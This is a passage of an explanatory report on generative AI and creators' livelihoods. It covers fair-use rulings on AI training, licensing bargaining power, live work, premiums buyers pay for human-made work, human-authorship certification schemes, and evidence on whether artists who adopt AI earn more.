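Whether companies must pay for training depends largely on the courts. American judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the original work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books, and Judge Vince Chhabria considered three ways this might have harmed them.

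Llama might have given readers parts of the books for free, but tests couldn't get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them. The authors also argued that they had lost the fee Meta might have paid for a licence. Chhabria thought this was circular, because authors are entitled to a fee only if the law already requires permission. The third possible harm was market dilution. Meta had copied books to build a program that can produce endless competing ones, so authors might sell fewer books even if no AI book copied a sentence of theirs.

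Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025. He thought the dilution argument would often win, but these authors had barely raised it and had no evidence of lost sales. Because this wasn't a class action, the decision on training binds only the thirteen authors who sued. He also rejected the claim that requiring permission would stop the technology, reasoning that companies that needed the books so much would find a way to pay for them.

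Alsup had rejected the same argument in the Anthropic case two days earlier. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Chhabria replied that a schoolchild can't produce countless books in a fraction of the time.

An author who makes the argument again will have better evidence than the thirteen authors did, including the Amazon sales records that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, although these show associations, not causes. Connecting lost sales with the copying will be harder, because AI romances would compete with a novelist's books almost as much if the model had never trained on those books.

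American courts partly address this by asking what would happen to the market if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so an author can point to the effect of copying everyone's books. The comparison is then between a model trained on all novels and one trained on none. Even that difference might be modest. Adding fiction didn't raise the Norwegian models' average score, though those tests didn't include storytelling.

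### Rulings that affect payment

In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026) counts more than 100 American copyright cases against AI companies and argues that licensing supports innovation. The table draws mainly on *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026), a survey of recent outcomes for the non-profit Creative Commons.

| Case | Outcome | Effect on payment |
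|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US) | Training on legally acquired books is fair use | A company can buy a copy of a book instead of a licence |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US) | Meta won for lack of evidence | Nothing owed for the training, but other authors can try again |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (US) | Training was not fair use where a company copied legal summaries to build a rival product | Direct competitors may need a licence |
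| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK) | The image model contains no stored pictures, so it doesn't count as an infringing copy | Artists can't demand payment merely because a company offers a model in Britain |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | OpenAI infringed copyright by storing lyrics in its model and reproducing them | A songwriters' society can demand payment for memorised lyrics |
| *Like Company v. Google* (EU) | Not yet decided; the court's adviser would generally allow training unless the owner opts out | Opting out might create a need for a licence |

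Apart from *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, none of these outcomes clearly requires a company to pay for ordinary training on lawfully obtained material whose owner hasn't opted out. The settlement ended the case without setting a precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Authors kept the right to sue Anthropic over its models' output and over anything it did after 25 August 2025.

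### When a group's refusal has force

A company won't pay more for a licence than it would cost to use the work without one. If Alsup's ruling stands, that cost for a published novel is roughly the price of a second-hand copy plus the labour of scanning it. The company that licensed HarperCollins books agreed to pay $5,000 per book before that ruling, presumably in part to avoid legal risk. Refusing a licence gives rightsholders more bargaining power when a company can't simply buy a copy, as with unpublished work, paywalled archives or a constant supply of news.

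If the law did require permission, the outcome would depend on how many creators refused. Roughly,

share that must refuse = 1 − (works the company needs ÷ works available)

If a company needs ten million drawings and could license any of 100 million, more than 90% of the owners would have to refuse before it ran short. Until then, anyone who refuses gets nothing, and the company can buy from whoever accepts the lowest price. But if it needs 10,000 specialist medical drawings and only 12,000 exist, it would run short once just over a sixth of the owners refused.

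Substitutes limit the price even then. A company could train on works that are out of copyright or openly licensed, as Comma's developers did, or pay people to make new ones. If an illustrator will draw a suitable picture for $50, no group can charge much more than that for an existing one. A rising price also makes the free-rider problem worse.

The Hollywood writers were in a strong position because their union covered most of the people who wrote for the big studios, members faced penalties for working during the strike, and the law obliged the studios to negotiate. Self-employed writers' nearest equivalent is probably a collecting society such as ALCS, because it can set terms for many of them without an obvious price-fixing problem. The British collective licence is voluntary, though, and began by inviting publishers to opt in, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective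 AI licensing scheme*. An AI company that doesn't like the price can decline the licence and train on something else.

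## Live work, human-made labels and working with AI

Creators who can't stop companies from training on their work, or charge them much for doing so, often hear that they should sell something a model can't supply. They could appear in person, or persuade buyers to pay more for human work. Some people advise them to use AI themselves.

### What happened to musicians

The music business is the usual precedent for relying on live work. Napster, a program that let people copy songs from each other's computers, appeared in 1999. The Recording Industry Association of America put US revenue from recorded music at $14.6 billion that year and about $7 billion by the mid-2010s. Meanwhile, North American concert ticket sales rose from $1.5 billion in 1999 to $4.6 billion in 2009, according to the trade magazine Pollstar.

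Stars took much of that money. The economist Alan Krueger calculated in *The Economics of Real Superstars* (2005) that the top 1% of performers received 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003. Most of those years came before Napster, so file-sharing can't explain the whole change. Krueger suggested that musicians had kept ticket prices low because concerts helped sell albums, and raised them when album sales fell.

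Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen (2012), in *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution*, found that file-sharing cut album sales but raised less famous artists' concert income, perhaps because more people heard their music. File-sharing had little effect on stars' concert income.

That benefit probably doesn't carry over to generative AI. Some listeners who discover a musician through a pirated song may buy a concert ticket, but viewers don't discover an illustrator when an AI picture replaces the illustrator's drawing.

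Streaming eventually revived recorded music, but US revenue of $17.7 billion in 2024 was still about a third below its 1999 level after inflation. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports that streaming brought in 69% of global recorded-music revenue in 2024, and that 70% of that money went to artists and their labels in proportion to their streams. Under that rule, a million AI songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million streams, so streaming is open to the same dilution as Kindle Unlimited.

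### Live work for writers and illustrators

Novelists at festivals don't perform their novels the way bands on stage perform the songs they sell as recordings. Audiences for talks are also small. In CREATe's 2018 survey, writers who spent at least half their working time writing got about 70% of their writing income from publishers and 9% from lectures. If their publishing income fell by a tenth, their lecture income would have to grow by nearly 80% to make up for it.

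If many writers turned to live work at once, they would compete for the same school and festival budgets, and organisers have reason to prefer writers the audience knows. The recent growth in American in-person entertainment jobs doesn't help writers much, because those jobs are in performing arts and spectator sports.

Illustrators can teach workshops, draw portraits at events or sell prints at conventions. One artist in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* said that most conventions ban AI work from the areas where artists sell, which gives convention stalls some protection from AI. But a weekend at a stall takes time away from drawing, and the artist may have to pay for travel and the table.

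Live work suits some people much less than others. About a quarter of the artists in that survey identified as disabled, and the researchers point out that art may be a more accessible career because it often doesn't require in-person employment. Live work removes that advantage. Streaming a drawing session online could help, and one study listed in National Affairs' *Selling Advice* found that live streams increased viewers' engagement with amateur musicians. That finding doesn't show how many viewers would pay to watch an illustrator.

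### Whether buyers pay more for human work

In the *Struggle Premium* (2026) survey, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. But they didn't have to spend any money, and experiments with real money have had less encouraging results.

For *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. All 654 participants read the same text, but half believed Brown had written it and half knew it came from ChatGPT. The researchers stopped them halfway through and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw then set the price, so participants had no reason to understate what the ending was worth to them.

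Readers who knew the story was AI-written rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity and literary merit, but the amounts the two groups would pay differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%. Even the 37% who said they valued human writing more didn't pay significantly more for it. Judging by the published margins of error, the experiment could have missed a premium of about 10%. It also tested people who were already halfway through a story, and a label might matter more to someone choosing what to read.

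In music, by contrast, a 2024 experiment that ProMarket describes found that listeners liked AI songs better than human ones, but telling them which songs were AI-made reduced what they would pay. The drop came mainly from pop listeners. An earlier experiment with electronic dance music found no such drop.

Researchers disagree about whether people value visual art less when AI helped make it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites auction experiments by Mandel and Imas in which people bid less for art they believed involved AI, and even slight AI involvement lowered bids sharply. But Lane, Pickard and Walker titled their 2025 paper on the question *No Silver Lining: Consumer Indifference Between Human and AI Production*. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a larger experiment with auctions of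 prints and of mugs bearing haiku, predicts lower bids for AI items. Some collectors pay well for art they know is AI-made. A 2025 Christie's auction raised more than $700,000 and beat its estimates, according to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*.

A modest premium wouldn't restore most of the lost income. In the earlier example, ten illustrators sold pictures at $2 each, and AI pictures cut each illustrator's income from $100 to $67. To bring back the $100, a "human-made" label would have to let them charge $3 without losing any sales. A compulsory label on the AI pictures could also help. If it halved the weight buyers gave those pictures, each illustrator would earn $80.

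The EU's AI Act now requires some labelling, but according to ProMarket, a song with AI-written lyrics or backing can go unlabelled if a person keeps final oversight.

### When nobody knows who made it

Buyers usually have no reliable label, so they have to guess whether a work is human-made. In late 2024 a blog asked its readers which of 50 pictures were human-made, and 11,123 people took part. The median participant got 60% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers and found that people tended to assume their favourites were human-made. Participants judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time.

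This held for AI pictures as much as for human ones. Among the participants most hostile to AI art, 47% picked an AI picture as their favourite. In every opinion group, from the most hostile to the most positive, between a third and two-fifths of people chose as their favourite an AI picture that they believed a person had made. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, so they were probably better than the average generated image. Even so, a seller who doesn't disclose using AI may collect whatever premium buyers will pay for human work.

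### Certifying human work

Several organisations now offer writers a mark to put on their books.

| Scheme | Who uses it | Basis for granting the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US, UK and Canada) | Authors, through writers' organisations | The author's own declaration |
| Authenticity Initiative | Authors, for $50 a year | A pledge not to use AI-generated content |
| Verify My Writing | Writers | A score of at least 95 out of 100 from the detector Pangram |
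| Books By People (UK) | Publishers | An account of how the author wrote the book, its manuscript history and an analysis of the text |

The Authors Guild started its Human Authored label in January 2025. Under its *Human Authored FAQ*, writers may use AI for spell-checking and a little high-level brainstorming, but not to rewrite whole sentences. The label is free for members, and others pay $10 a title after proving their identity. The Guild does not check the books for AI text, because it knows of no truly reliable test.

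Legal risk is meant to deter authors from falsely certifying books, because doing so breaches a contract and infringes a trademark. The Authors Guild also limits authors to ten titles a year unless they get permission. The $10 fee alone would deter few people, since an extra ten cents per copy would cover it after 100 sales. The limit on titles matters more. A writer like Coral Hart, who used chatbots to publish 200 romances in a year, could certify only ten of them without permission.

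In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, the publishing commentator Friedman thinks certification isn't meaningful without independent checks. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who aren't candid about their AI use. The Authors Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, replied that most authors are honest and worry about liability, and that licence agreements are the standard way to enforce a trademark. The Guild also argues that publishers already rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original. But Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* mentions a cover artist who falsely swore that no AI had gone into a piece.

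Books By People looks at evidence of how an author wrote a book. 中央社's *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), a Taiwanese news agency report, says that five publishers have joined and that the first marked books should appear by the end of 2026. Britain's Intellectual Property Office has registered the mark but doesn't check individual books.

Few books carry any of these marks. By September 2026, the British version of the Human Authored mark had about 1,400 authors and 2,000 books (Dillon, *Human Authored*, 2026). By comparison, Reimers and Waldfogel's figures imply that about 1.45 million new English-language ebooks without detected AI text appeared on Amazon in 2025. Readers can't assume an unmarked book is AI-written, so the mark does little to help them identify AI books. Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead chose a model contract that requires authors to disclose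 AI use (Entangled Text, *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels*, 2026).

Nobody has shown that certification raises income. Friedman knows of no study in which certified books gained market value, and publishers don't seem eager to certify. The mark may still help protect authors against false accusations of using AI, over which some novelists have already lost contracts.

Illustrators have even less to rely on, because the writers' schemes certify text, though the Society of Authors hopes to add illustrated works later. Some artists now record themselves drawing to prove they didn't use AI. Technical standards such as Content Credentials attach a record of edits and AI use to a file, but McGurk and Khachaturov point out that this doesn't establish whether a person's judgement was essential to the work. They propose recording who did what without continuously monitoring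 workers, in a form they could take from one platform to another. They warn that otherwise the platforms that run the verification could keep the premium.

### Whether adopters earn more

The best-known early evidence in favour of artists using AI is *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024), which covers more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted image generators produced 25% more works, and each view of their work became 50% more likely to earn a "favourite".

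Favourites don't measure income, and these artists were the first to try the tools, which were then a novelty. On Pixiv, AI images soon received slightly fewer bookmarks each than other illustrations. An individual's early advantage also shrinks as rivals adopt the same tools.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), professionals with ChatGPT finished writing tasks in about 40% less time and produced better work. At an unchanged fee, a copywriter who saves that much time earns 67% more an hour. The copywriter's income rises by 67% only if more orders fill the spare hours, and freelance writing orders have been falling. If clients cut the fee by 40% because they know about the time saved, the hourly gain disappears.

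The evidence on novelists is no more encouraging. When the same author published books with and without AI text, the AI books attracted 30% to 35% fewer ratings. If sales followed ratings, an author would need to publish about 50% more books to reach the same number of readers, but most of the novelists using AI in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study didn't publish any faster. Some AI users have earned a lot, but in the Nikkei survey of Japanese visual creators, more than twice as many had lost income to AI as had gained. Few studies follow the earnings of people who adopt AI, so the typical effect on income could be positive, zero or negative.

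### Why most professional artists refuse

Of the 378 professional visual artists surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 92% strongly disliked it. Some had tried early versions and found the results unusable, while others stopped when they learned how companies had collected the training images.

Artists can also lose clients by using AI. One illustrator said that art directors "will blacklist immediately" anyone they catch with AI art. Another said that publishing clients strictly forbid AI but advertising clients are more relaxed about it. Employees of large companies were more likely to face pressure to use AI, sometimes so strong that it felt compulsory.

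In an invented example, an illustrator earns £12,500 a year and could earn £1,250 more by using AI secretly. If there is a one in ten chance each year that clients find out and all leave, the expected loss in the first year is also £1,250. The clients might never come back, so the risk isn't worth taking. An illustrator whose clients want quick advertising mock-ups faces a much smaller risk.

The survey probably overstates how many artists refuse. The researchers recruited through conventions, trusted artists and social media, and said the study was about AI's effect on work, a description that tends to attract people with strong complaints. Most respondents lived in North America or Europe. Still, many of these artists have commercial as well as moral reasons to refuse. One said that the spread of AI art had "just brought me more customers".

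### Who has these options

McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers to pay high premiums for verified human work but doubt that this market can support many people. They think much of the demand will come from rich buyers who want human work partly for status. A painter with a gallery can reach those buyers more easily than an illustrator who makes stock pictures.

Most others need a loyal audience. An illustrator who wants to replace £12,500 a year with subscriptions that each bring in £4 a month after fees needs about 260 subscribers. If 2% of followers pay, that takes 13,000 followers, who could take years to gather. Until then, savings, a partner's income or another job has to cover the bills.

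AI tools are easier to take up because they cost little and don't require an audience, but that also lets many rivals use them. Creators whose clients forbid AI have to give up those clients before using it.

Artists need people to see their work to build an audience, so posting less to keep it out of AI training would make it harder to gain the 13,000 followers.
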